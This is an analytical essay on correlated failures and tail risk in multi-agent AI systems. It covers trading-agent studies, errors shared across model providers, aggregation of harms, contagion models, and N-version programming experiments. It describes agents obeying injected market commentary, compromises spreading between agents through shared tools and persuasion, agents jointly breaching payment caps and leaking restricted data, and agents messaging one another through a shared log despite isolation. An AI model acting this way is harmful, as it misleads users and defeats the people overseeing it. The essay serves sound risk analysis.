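In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied whether trading agents act alike and how that affects a market. They asked seven models how they would trade in 64 invented situations, which varied in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. Any competent trader buys when the price is too low, so agreement on that point is not a concern. The researchers therefore used a regression to remove the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained, then measured how strongly the remaining behaviour was correlated across the 21 pairs of models.

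More capable pairs were more strongly correlated, and the effect was statistically significant with both measures of capability. Whether the same company had built both models was not significant (p = 0.39 with one measure and 0.28 with the other). If σ² is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour and ρ the average correlation between two models, the variance of the average over N models is

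$$\rho\,\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Only the second term disappears as N grows. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and levelled off at 0.010 for a large group, so a large group is about as steady as two independent models.

More capable models can make a system safer even if their errors are more correlated, because they may fail less often. Suppose two models are each wrong in 20% of cases and half of those errors coincide, so both are wrong in 10% of cases. If better models are each wrong in 5% of cases, both are wrong in only 4.5%, even if 90% of their errors coincide. Ross and colleagues recognise that greater capability can raise the correlation ρ while lowering the variance σ², which pushes the product ρσ² in opposite directions. Their claim that better models can create riskier systems holds only if the correlation rises faster than the variance falls.

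Their market simulations show how much depends on the information that agents receive. AI traders and random traders traded an asset for 100 rounds, during which its true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. All the AI traders in a simulation used the same model, and the researchers tried three models. As AI traders replaced random ones, the average gap between price and true value fell steadily. Acting alike helped because the agents all pushed the price toward the true value.

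In another set of simulations, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. This time, the market became less accurate as the share of AI traders increased. With only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Depending on the model, between 42% and 68% of orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

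The false comments acted as a common shock and did more damage in a market with more agents that could respond to them. Each simulated market contained only one AI model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have resisted better. The comments also contained an instruction, so the result partly reflects how readily the agents obeyed text they were given to read. Ross and colleagues ran each condition with false comments only three times and describe the market as simplified.

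### Does mixing providers help?

Ross and colleagues argue that using models from more providers doesn't address the main reason agents act alike, which in their data is capability. But their test of the provider effect was weak. Their appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three same-company pairs. With so small a sample, the test could easily miss a real effect.

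Kim and colleagues had far more pairs and did find an effect of sharing a company, though its size varied. On the 71-model leaderboard, two models from the same company gave matching wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. In the same regression, the rate was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the 349-model leaderboard, the company effect was 6.6 points and the accuracy effect was 5.0. Chen found that errors on a mixture of tests had a correlation of 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different companies. On a harder one, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

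Choosing models from different companies is a poor substitute for checking whether they fail on different cases. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Bhardwaj and colleagues advise developers to choose a different model for a backup agent and not to assume that a different vendor adds anything.

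Using different models can help, but the measured gains are modest. Chen compared repeated answers from the best model with answers from several models of similar accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the mixed group. With three answers on each side, the mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. Mixing models of unequal quality could reduce accuracy. Across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, majority voting on the harder test was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models could outvote it.

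How much a second model reduces tail risk depends on how often it still works when the first one fails. In the earlier swarm example, moving half the agents to a second model roughly halved the expected shortfall (ES) at level 0.999, but only because the two models had independent shocks. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, an agent using another company's model still failed in 87% of the cases where the first agent did. If rare catastrophes overlapped as much, the reduction in ES would be much smaller.

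Some causes of failure lie outside the models, so replacing a model can't remove them. False market commentary can mislead every agent that reads it, whichever company built the agent. Unclear instructions can also cause shared errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) traced many of the errors shared by programs from different AI coding agents to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

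### From wrong answers to catastrophes

Benchmark results apply most directly to systems in which several models examine the same case. If a payment needs approval from three agents, a high co-failure rate means the second and third checks add less safety than one would expect from their separate error rates.

The results are harder to apply to a swarm whose agents each work on something different. In a benchmark, every model answers the same question, but several hundred copies of an insurance agent receive different claims. If every copy would misread a certain unusual claim, and such claims arrive one at a time, the mistakes are isolated. Many agents fail at once only if something triggers the shared weakness in all of them, such as a faulty update or an attacker who knows the weakness and sends the same bad claim to every agent. Chen's β doesn't measure how often that happens. Since an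 attacker can trigger the weakness deliberately, how often it causes mistakes in ordinary use may be a poor measure of the danger.

Catastrophes should also be much rarer than the failures in these studies, and rare failures may not overlap to the same degree. Bhardwaj and colleagues provide limited evidence on this in one of their smaller experiments. With Grok 4.5 as the first agent, it failed on only 1.7% of tasks, and the second agent, still Mistral Small 24B, failed on 5.9%. Both failed on 33 of the 1,901 tasks, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent. Joint failures were much less common than with the weaker first agent, but the ratio of actual to expected joint failures rose from about 2.5 to about 17. Some of that excess may have come from errors passed along rather than a shared weakness, because the second agent received the first one's output.

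The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents built on the same model or using the same tools may fail together, but describes the empirical evidence from deployed systems as limited. Six months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cited earlier work calling for methods to detect correlated failures among agents. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, because companies have been running large swarms of agents for only a short time.

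## What if components affect one another?

Adding up component risks gives a safe upper bound only if the system's harm is at most the sum of the harms that each component does. When components affect one another, the system's harm can exceed that sum, and the bound can then fail even for expected shortfall (ES). Two components that are harmless alone may do harm together, in which case testing each separately gives a risk of zero under any risk measure. A component may also fail more often in the system than in its own test because another component misleads or compromises it. Experiments in simulated workplaces show that agents often cause harm in combination. The theory of how failures spread between agents is well developed, but its main parameters are unknown for any real swarm.

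### From component losses to system harm

An aggregation function is a rule that turns the losses of all the components on one occasion into a single figure for the harm the system does. If Λ is the function, the system's loss is

$$L=\Lambda(L_1,\dots,L_n).$$

For stolen money, Λ is the sum of the component losses. For the drone that flies between rooms, Λ is the largest component loss. If three agents must all approve a payment, a bad payment goes through only if all three make a mistake, so Λ is the smallest component loss. In other systems, lasting harm begins only past a threshold. For example, if staff can reverse ten wrong payments a day, there is no lasting harm until the eleventh wrong payment that day.

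The table shows what these rules imply for five components that each fail with probability 1%. The sum and the maximum both belong in the top row because both are above zero whenever any component causes a loss.

| The system does harm if | Failures are independent | All fail together | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any component fails | 4.9% | 1% | 5% |
| At least three fail | 0.001% | 1% | 1.7% |
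| All five fail | 0.00000001% | 1% | 1% |

The 1.7% figure applies when components always fail in groups of exactly three, which spreads the 5% total over as many harmful events as possible.

Separate tests can still bound the system's risk when harm grows faster than the sum. Suppose that the harm is never more than K times the sum of the component losses. Then any coherent risk measure ρ satisfies

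$$\rho(L)\;\le\;K\,\big(\rho(L_1)+\dots+\rho(L_n)\big).$$

For the sum, the maximum and the minimum, K is 1. But suppose a hospital's loss is 1 if one scheduling agent fails, 2 if two fail, and 300 if three or more fail, because it then has to close its emergency department. The loss from three failures is 100 times the sum of the separate losses, so K is 100 and each agent's risk budget has to be 100 times smaller. The method doesn't work if the system can do harm when every component's own loss is zero, because then no value of K is large enough.

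### Harm that arises only in combination

Suppose a company has one agent that can read salary records but can write only to other agents, and another that can email anyone but can't read the records. A tester who runs either agent alone will never find a leak, because a leak requires both the records and a way to send them out. When both agents are running, on 2% of days the email agent asks the records agent for a salary file and sends it to someone outside the company.

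Each agent's loss in its own test is always zero, so its average loss, value-at-risk (VaR), ES and worst case are zero too, but the system leaks data on 2% of days. Subadditivity still correctly guarantees that the risk of L₁ + L₂ is at most zero, but L₁ + L₂ is not the system's loss.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated workplaces to measure failures of this kind. In one of them, five customer-service agents could each pay compensation to the same customer. Each agent had its own approval limit, and company policy capped the customer's total. In 47 of 60 runs (78%), the agents stayed within their own limits but together exceeded the cap. Each of the ten models tested did this at least once. The agents could look up earlier payments, but they did so less often under stronger pressure to meet performance targets.

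In another workplace, an agent passed a request to a specialist agent that could read restricted data. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached someone who had no right to it. The specialist never asked what the requester was allowed to see, although it could have.

Later agents sometimes caught such errors. In a test about a customer discount, false information entered during a handoff in 96 cases, and the workflow stopped it from reaching the customer in 60 of them. But in the test with restricted data, the agent that relayed the specialist's answers passed on 70 of the 73 disclosures in them.

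Ma and colleagues designed each workplace to make a particular failure possible, so these rates don't measure how often such failures happen in real companies. The harms were also small and frequent, unlike the catastrophes in the tail. But the experiments show that capable models from several companies can each keep to their own limits and still together break a limit that applies to all of them.

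Some of these failures have a simple remedy. If five agents share a cap of $40, limiting what each may pay a customer to $8 guarantees that they stay within it, though they will have to refuse some reasonable payments. This is a risk budget for payments instead of harm. A data leak can't be divided up this way, because it takes only one agent that can read a file and another that can send it. Ma and colleagues therefore changed the handoff itself, so that each request carried the requester's permissions. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted data leaked.

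*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) proposes that developers first argue that each subsystem is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, then look for ways in which several subsystems could cause one together. This avoids treating a risk estimate of zero for every subsystem as proof that the whole system is safe. But it relies on someone thinking of the dangerous combinations, and a system with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

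### Aggregating first and measuring afterwards

A regulator can avoid adding up separate risks by calculating the system's harm in every scenario and then applying a risk measure to the results. Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, write such a systemic risk measure as

$$\rho_{\mathrm{sys}}(L_1,\dots,L_n)=\rho\big(\Lambda(L_1,\dots,L_n)\big).$$

They prove that every measure that satisfies their axioms has this form. The most important axiom in the proof requires consistency between scenarios. If one economy's pattern of losses is at least as bad as another's in every scenario, with each scenario judged separately, then the first economy must be at least as risky overall. CoVaR, another measure from finance, is the VaR of the whole system given that a particular institution is in distress.

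The choice of Λ matters as much as the choice of ρ. Chen and colleagues point out that if a regulator adds up profits and losses, one bank's profit cancels another's loss, although the regulator usually can't move the money between them. The sum also treats one firm that loses 100 the same as 100 firms that lose 1 each.

Λ can also include knock-on losses. Suppose firm A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and C owes money to outsiders. A loses 10 and repays B 10 less than it owes. B then pays C 10 less, and C pays outsiders 10 less, so unpaid debts total 30. A regulator could prevent this by giving A 10 at the start. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, Λ is the lowest achievable total of unpaid debt and emergency money, with each unit of emergency money counting for more than a unit of unpaid debt. If emergency money counts double, the rescue counts as 20, which is less than 30, so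 A's loss of 10 adds 20 to the system's harm. Testing B and C separately would have revealed no problem with either.

However, their main theorem excludes harm that arises only in combination. It requires Λ to be convex and positively homogeneous, which together make Λ subadditive. Let a be the amount of data that the records agent reads and b the amount that the email agent can send. Neither agent does harm without the other, so

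$$\Lambda(a,b)\;\le\;\Lambda(a,0)+\Lambda(0,b)=0.$$

The leak would have to count as harmless. The rule that all components must fail isn't convex either. Chen and colleagues extend their result to non-convex measures, such as those based on VaR, and *Risk-Consistent Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* (2016) allows an even wider range of aggregation functions.

In the convex case, a regulator can always divide the system's risk among the firms so that no group bears more than the risk it would have on its own. Without convexity this can be impossible, as it is for the salary leak. Each agent has zero risk alone, so neither can bear any of the system's risk, yet that risk is positive. A developer who wants a risk budget for the leak therefore has to assign it to the pair.

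The timing of protection also matters. *Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* (2020) contrasts measures that add capital after aggregating the losses with measures that give it to each institution beforehand. In the three-firm example, giving A 10 at the start is enough, but if nobody acts until the chain has ended, 30 of debt goes unpaid. For AI agents that can do irreversible harm, protection has to be in place before they act.

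### How a compromise spreads

Nagaraj and Lee model a swarm in which one compromised agent can compromise others through shared tools or credentials. Each agent is linked to a random set of other agents, and a compromise passes along each link independently with the same probability. The branching ratio R is the average number of links per agent multiplied by that probability. If agents have ten links on average and a compromise passes along each with 15% probability, R is 1.5.

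When R is below 1, each round of spread is smaller on average than the one before. One compromise leads to 1 + R + R² + … compromised agents, which adds up to 1/(1−R). When R is above 1, a compromise can still die out early by luck, but otherwise it grows until it runs out of new agents to reach. Let S be the share of the swarm that it finally reaches. An agent escapes only if no compromised agent passes the problem on to it, which has probability e^(−RS) in a large swarm, so

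$$S = 1-e^{-RS}.$$

For R = 1.5, S is about 58%. In this model, S is also the probability that a compromise starting with one random agent grows into a large outbreak. The table gives approximate results for a swarm of 100,000 agents.

| Branching ratio R | Chance of a large outbreak | Share of the swarm it reaches | Average number compromised per starting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost none | – | 2 |
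| 0.9 | Almost none | – | 10 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 18% | 3,100 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 58% | 34,000 |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 63,000 |

A small change in R near 1 therefore has a very large effect on the tail. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulations of swarms of 4,000 agents, the results above the threshold differed from the formula by an average of half a percentage point.

Testing agents separately can't detect the change, because it measures how often each agent fails on its own. An agent that fails once in a billion days on its own would fail about 34,000 times as often in this swarm if R were 1.5. A developer could add up the components' risks correctly and still be far off, because the failure rates in the sum were wrong.

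Contagion also weakens a precaution against common shocks, that of releasing an update to a few agents at a time. Nagaraj and Lee give a formula for how far exposure spreads when a share g of the swarm starts out exposed:

$$g_{\mathrm{eff}}=1-(1-g)\,e^{-R\,g_{\mathrm{eff}}}.$$

Suppose an update leaves 1% of agents vulnerable, and each vulnerable agent initially draws an average of R others into the same state. The final share of vulnerable agents is about 4.5% if R is 0.8, but 59% if R is 1.5.

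The exact threshold depends on the assumption that links are random. Real systems often have a coordinating agent or a shared workspace that connects to almost everything, and such hubs can let a compromise spread at a lower average number of links. Overlapping links have the opposite effect, since an agent can't be compromised twice. The model also starts the compromise in one place, but an attacker might start it in several. Nagaraj and Lee expect a sharp change of some kind in other networks too, but they have no data to estimate R.

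### Agents that defer to or persuade one another

Agents can affect each other without any technical fault. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that partly copy what the rest of the swarm is doing. Each agent's harm is the harm from its own faults, which averages μ, plus a fraction λ of the average harm that the others do. In a large swarm, the average harm per agent settles at

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\lambda}.$$

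With λ = 0.5, deference doubles the average harm. It also doubles the ES per agent when there is a common shock. But if there is no common shock and λ is fixed, a large swarm still has almost no tail, because the agents' separate faults average out before deference multiplies them.

The result is different if agents defer more under stress. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, μ is 0.15, and λ is 0.1 in normal conditions but rises to 0.6 during a stressful period, which has probability 3%. The average harm per agent rises from 0.167 to 0.375 during stress. At level 0.95, the ES is 0.292, compared with an expected harm of 0.173. The agents share no model, prompt or tool. Their harms rise together only because they all defer more to one another at the same time, so giving every agent a different model would not help.

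Nobody has tested whether AI agents defer more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call the idea a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), who had language models play a trading game that other researchers had run with finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. This suggests that AI agents are less inclined to follow others by default. But when Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit, they began to follow others in some cases where doing so was profitable. Deference therefore seems to depend on instructions, which a company may write without considering their effect on the swarm.

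A compromise can also spread by persuasion. A compromised agent may ask another to do something harmful and make the request look authorised. The second agent then acts with its own legitimate permissions, so controls on shared credentials don't stop it. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, R is the average number of agents that one compromised agent compromises technically plus the average number it persuades. If these are 0.8 and 0.4, R is 1.2 and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the swarm, even though an audit of the technical links alone would have found a ratio of 0.8, below the outbreak threshold of 1. If persuasion also contributes 0.8, R is 1.6 and the outbreak reaches 64%.

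Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent talked into a harmful action can spread the problem by both routes. If it can only persuade others, a large outbreak requires one of the two numbers to exceed 1 by itself, and neither example would produce such an outbreak. Nagaraj and Lee think the assumption usually holds when agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often to write something that other agents will read. They recommend using the sum as the cautious choice.

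An operator who sees many agents fail at once can't tell from the totals whether the cause was a common shock, contagion or deference, because all three make failures cluster. Nagaraj and Lee suggest varying which agents can contact each other and comparing the results, which a company could do in a test environment.

### The interaction term in CENTRY

*CENTRY* handles interaction by assuming that the system's risk never exceeds the sum of the component risks by more than an error term, ε. The components are the system's datasets, hardware and models, and their risk budgets add up to B. If the probability that all the components stay within budget over a chosen period is at least 1−δ, the probability that the system's risk stays at or below B + ε is also at least 1−δ.

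The proof is sound, but how useful the guarantee is depends on the size of ε. If there is a limit to the harm a system can do, a valid ε always exists, because it can be set to the greatest possible harm, but the guarantee would then be useless. In the salary leak, both component risks are zero, so ε has to cover all of the system's risk.

Contagion can also make ε change suddenly. If each agent in the earlier swarm of 100,000 has a one in a billion chance per day of starting a compromise, and each compromised agent counts as one unit of harm, the separate risks add up to 0.0001 units a day. With R = 0.9, the expected harm is about 0.001 units a day, so ε is 0.0009. With R = 1.5, the expected harm and ε are both about 3.4. A new shared tool that raised R from 0.9 to 1.5 would therefore make ε nearly 4,000 times larger without changing the result of any agent's separate test.

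*CENTRY* warns that developers of complex systems may need to estimate the interaction term ε instead of assuming it is small. It adds that interactions between several AI systems may require more components and terms. Estimating ε requires observing the components working together, so component tests alone can't provide the guarantee.

### When isolation fails

A developer may justify treating agents separately by isolating them so that they can't communicate. If several hundred supposedly isolated agents could all write to the same log file and began leaving one another messages there, any risk calculation that treated them as separate would be wrong, however carefully each one had been tested. The log would also be a hub. Nagaraj and Lee's formula is for a random network without a hub, so it would be a poor guide to how far a compromise could spread.

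Even a small chance that isolation breaks down can account for most of the tail risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 payment agents, the probability of more than ten failures in a day was below one in a billion billion if the agents failed independently. Now suppose isolation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down each day, and when it does, there is a 10% chance that more than ten agents fail. The daily probability of more than ten failures is then at least 1 in 10,000. Improving the individual agents will barely reduce it unless the improvements also make a breakdown less likely or less harmful.

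## When does splitting a task make the system safer?

Splitting a task makes a system safer if several components must then fail before harm occurs, or if it limits the harm that one failure can do. The first benefit shrinks when the same cases are difficult for several components, and the second shrinks when one cause can make many components fail at once. Experiments with independently written programs show that redundancy still helps, though far less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

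### Many bounded services instead of one agent

The argument for modular AI is older than today's swarms. Researchers studying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, had typically imagined one rational agent pursuing a goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) traced that picture to an idealised model of human decision-makers and proposed thinking of AI as a large collection of services that each perform a task. According to the slides for a talk that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, research and development is also a bundle of tasks that AI can automate. Automated development could therefore keep producing new services until they covered everything a general agent could do. At the EA Global conference (2018), Drexler said agents would be useful products of this technology but not its centre.

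Splitting a task can make a system safer by limiting each service. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes a service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Such limits cap the possible loss even if nobody can estimate how often the component fails. If an agent can lose at most $1,000, its expected shortfall (ES) is at most $1,000 at every level. If losses are additive, 100 such agents can lose at most $100,000 together, whatever weaknesses they share.

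Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, accepted that services could be safer and easier to control, but worried that malicious people could misuse them and that it would still be hard to make AI systems aim at broadly beneficial outcomes. Another difficulty is that many of today's agents run on general-purpose language models. Their permissions, tools and budgets limit what they can do, so the protection depends on how well those limits are enforced.

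Dividing permissions can also mean that it takes two mistakes to cause a harm instead of one. Suppose a single agent can read salary records and email anyone, and outsiders trick it into leaking a file on 1% of days. The company then splits the job between one agent that reads the records and another that sends email. If each would wrongly cooperate on 1% of days, independently of the other, a leak happens on 0.01% of days. If the email agent sends whatever it receives, leaks still happen on 1% of days.

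### The arithmetic of redundancy

If harm requires all n components to fail, and each fails independently with probability q, the probability of harm is qⁿ. Three independent checks that each miss 1% of dangerous actions would all miss only one in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the example of a protection system for an industrial plant with two channels, each with its own sensors and computers. Either channel can shut the plant down, so the system fails only if both channels fail.

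The price is more false alarms. If each of three agents wrongly blocks 1% of good payments and any one of them can stop a payment, the company could lose up to 3% of its good payments. A majority vote avoids most of these errors but gives less protection, since a dangerous payment goes through when any two agents miss it. With independent errors, the probability of that is

$$3q^2-2q^3\approx 0.03\%.$$

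Running identical copies of a component on identical inputs can protect against some flaws, even though every copy shares them. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step and survived 82% of their software failures. Many of those failures happened only in a particular machine state, and the two copies were rarely in the same state. Rerunning an AI agent may similarly correct an accidental slip, but it is less likely to correct a misunderstanding built into the model.

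### Why independent teams write programs that fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors have had no contact. Their model imagines every program that programmers might write for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on input x, which measures how difficult the input is. A developer picks two programs at random. On any particular input, the two fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

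$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=\big(E[\theta]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The squared average is the probability that two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so on average two programs fail together more often than that.

Suppose 1% of inputs have a failure rate of 10% and the rest have none. A single program then fails on 0.1% of inputs, so if two programs failed independently, they would fail together on one input in a million. But the same 1% of inputs are hard for both programs, and on those they fail together with probability 10% × 10% = 1%. Their joint failure rate is therefore 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than under independence. A failure by the first program is evidence that the input is hard, and raises the second program's probability of failure from 0.1% to 10%.

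The table compares this case with two others in which a single program also fails on 0.1% of inputs.

| Where the difficulty lies | Two programs both fail | Three programs all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every input has a failure rate of 0.1% | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1% of inputs have a failure rate of 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% of inputs defeat every program | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

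Testing programs one at a time on random inputs gives the same average failure rate in all three cases, even though redundancy helps a great deal in one and not at all in another.

Eckhardt and Lee also studied majority voting. They had no data on how difficulty varies, so they assumed a distribution in which a single program fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the assumed distribution it took seventeen programs.

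Voting can even raise the failure rate on the hardest inputs. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, a single program fails 60% of the time, a vote of three fails 65% of the time and a vote of five 68%, and the rate approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting doesn't raise the average failure rate if no input makes more than half of the programs fail, but an attacker would look for inputs that do. A veto prevents harm more reliably than a vote. If any one of three programs could block an action, a harmful action would get through only if all three missed the danger, which would happen 22% of the time on the same input.

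### Methods that find different cases hard

A developer can try to do better by making the versions differ on purpose. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, give each development method its own difficulty function. If one team uses method A and another uses method B, then

$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta_A\theta_B]=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

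The covariance, unlike the variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The requirement is demanding, though. Suppose each of two versions fails 10% of the time on its own hardest 1% of inputs and never fails elsewhere. If the two hard sets don't overlap, the versions never fail together. If a tenth of each set overlaps, they fail together on 1 in 100,000 inputs, ten times the rate expected if their failures were independent. The overlap has to be only 1% of each set for them to match the independent rate.

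Components built with different tools may still fail on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues had AI coding agents write the same program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using components that work on different principles is more promising. Littlewood and colleagues mention aircraft instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical effects. Similarly, an AI agent that makes payments might be combined with a spending limit in ordinary code. A persuasive message that deceives one language model may well deceive another, but it has no effect on code that checks whether a payment exceeds the limit.

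### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

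Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from the two universities failed on the same cases, and many of the shared failures came from subtle misunderstandings. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student considered only one of the two angles that make this true.

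Redundancy still helped. On average, a single program failed on about 7 in 10,000 cases and a vote among three failed on about 4 in 100,000, an improvement by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the factor would have been more than 600. Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular system.

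The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three former students argued that the experiment was too small, its testing was inadequate and a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes such a process, with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules to isolate the teams. The critics also cited a UCLA study that had found few identical faults in different programs.

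In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that they could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence. Counting identical faults does not test it, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also argued that the UCLA specification had dictated so much of the design that it left little room for diversity. They cited a NASA study of 20 programs that had also rejected independence, and one of the critics had taken part in it. In that study, the average failure rate fell from 0.6% for one program to 0.02% for three.

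Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on independence. Isolating the teams can't produce independence, since in Eckhardt and Lee's model even perfectly isolated teams fail together when some inputs are harder than others. But Knight and Leveson's conclusion was narrower than its reputation, because they rejected independence for one small application and did not claim that redundancy is useless.

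Forty years later, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, although groups of independent programs with the same failure rates would have averaged less than one. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting therefore protected well against one unusually bad program but much less against a mistake that many programs shared.

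It is also unclear whether redundancy is worth the effort. Littlewood and colleagues found too little public data to say whether the same effort spent on a single program would have made it equally reliable. Boeing decided against separately written versions for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines another trade-off, in which testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

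### Dividing a swarm into segments

Isolation can limit a failure that spreads from agent to agent. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion, a large outbreak reaches 58% of the swarm when the branching ratio R is 1.5. Dividing the swarm into ten equal segments with no links between them confines an outbreak to the segment where it starts, so it reaches at most 58% of that segment, or 5.8% of the swarm. The probability that the outbreak grows large within its segment is still 58%.

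This calculation assumes that each agent keeps as many links as before, all within its own segment. If the operator cuts the links between segments without replacing them, the benefit may be greater. Cutting a random network into two halves removes about half of each agent's links, which would lower R from 1.5 to 0.75 and prevent large outbreaks. The agents would also lose about half of the links they use for useful work.

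The cap applies to each starting point separately. An attacker who sets off large outbreaks in all ten segments reaches 58% of the swarm, the same as without segments. Segmentation then only makes the attack harder to launch, and perhaps not much harder if the attacker also has AI agents to look for ways in. Accidents can have several starting points too. A faulty update sent to every segment on the same day is a common shock, so segments need separate update schedules and credentials as well as separate networks.

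The segments must also keep compromised agents from persuading agents in other segments. If compromised agents can still send messages across the boundaries, and each persuades an average of 1.2 others to act harmfully and pass the message on, a large outbreak reaches at least 31% of the swarm, however many segments the technical network has. Nagaraj and Lee remark that nobody currently partitions the network that determines which agents can message one another.

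Separate groups can also reduce the risk from agents that defer to one another more under stress, because one group may be under stress while another is not. This works only if the groups face stress at different times, which is unlikely in a market-wide panic.

### When the tail falls, stays the same or rises

Suppose a single agent loses 100 with probability 0.1%. The table shows how several ways of splitting its work affect the tail. The approval case uses the earlier example, in which the same 1% of inputs are hard for both agents.

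| Design | Probability of any loss | ES at 0.99 | ES at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
| A second agent must approve each action | 0.01% | 1 | 10 |
| Ten copies with a tenth of the budget each, independent failures | 1.0% | 10 | 10.4 |
| Ten copies with a tenth of the budget each, shared weakness | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
| Ten-step pipeline, where an independent error in any step loses 100 | 1.0% | 99.6 | 100 |
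| Ten copies with the full budget each, shared weakness | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 |

Tail risk falls when harm requires another failure that doesn't always accompany the first, as with the approving agent. It also falls when each component can do only a fraction of the original harm and the components rarely fail together. The ten independent copies have small losses more often than the single agent, but they almost never lose everything at once, so only the ES at the stricter level improves.

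If the copies share a weakness, dividing the budget among them leaves the tail risk unchanged, because the ten small losses happen together and add up to the original large one. Splitting increases tail risk when it adds new ways to cause the full harm, as in the pipeline, or when it multiplies permissions, as when every copy gets the full budget. Even the ten-step pipeline would be less likely to cause a catastrophe than the single agent if each step failed less than 0.01% of the time and interactions between the steps caused no harm.

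## Can such rare failures be measured by testing?

Testing can show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs, but showing a failure rate near one in a billion usually takes far more runs than anyone can do. Certifying components separately can multiply the work several hundred times. Newer methods estimate the rates of rarer failures in AI models by sampling more efficiently or extrapolating from the worst cases, but they assume the tests resemble real use. The size of the rarest losses is even harder to measure than their probability.

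### What a series of successes proves

Suppose a system fails with probability q on each run, independently of the other runs. The probability of no failures in N tests is (1−q)^N, which is close to e^(−qN) when q is small. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, a system with qN above 3 would pass all N tests less than 5% of the time. A tester who sees no failures can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that

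$$q \;\le\; \frac{3}{N}.$$

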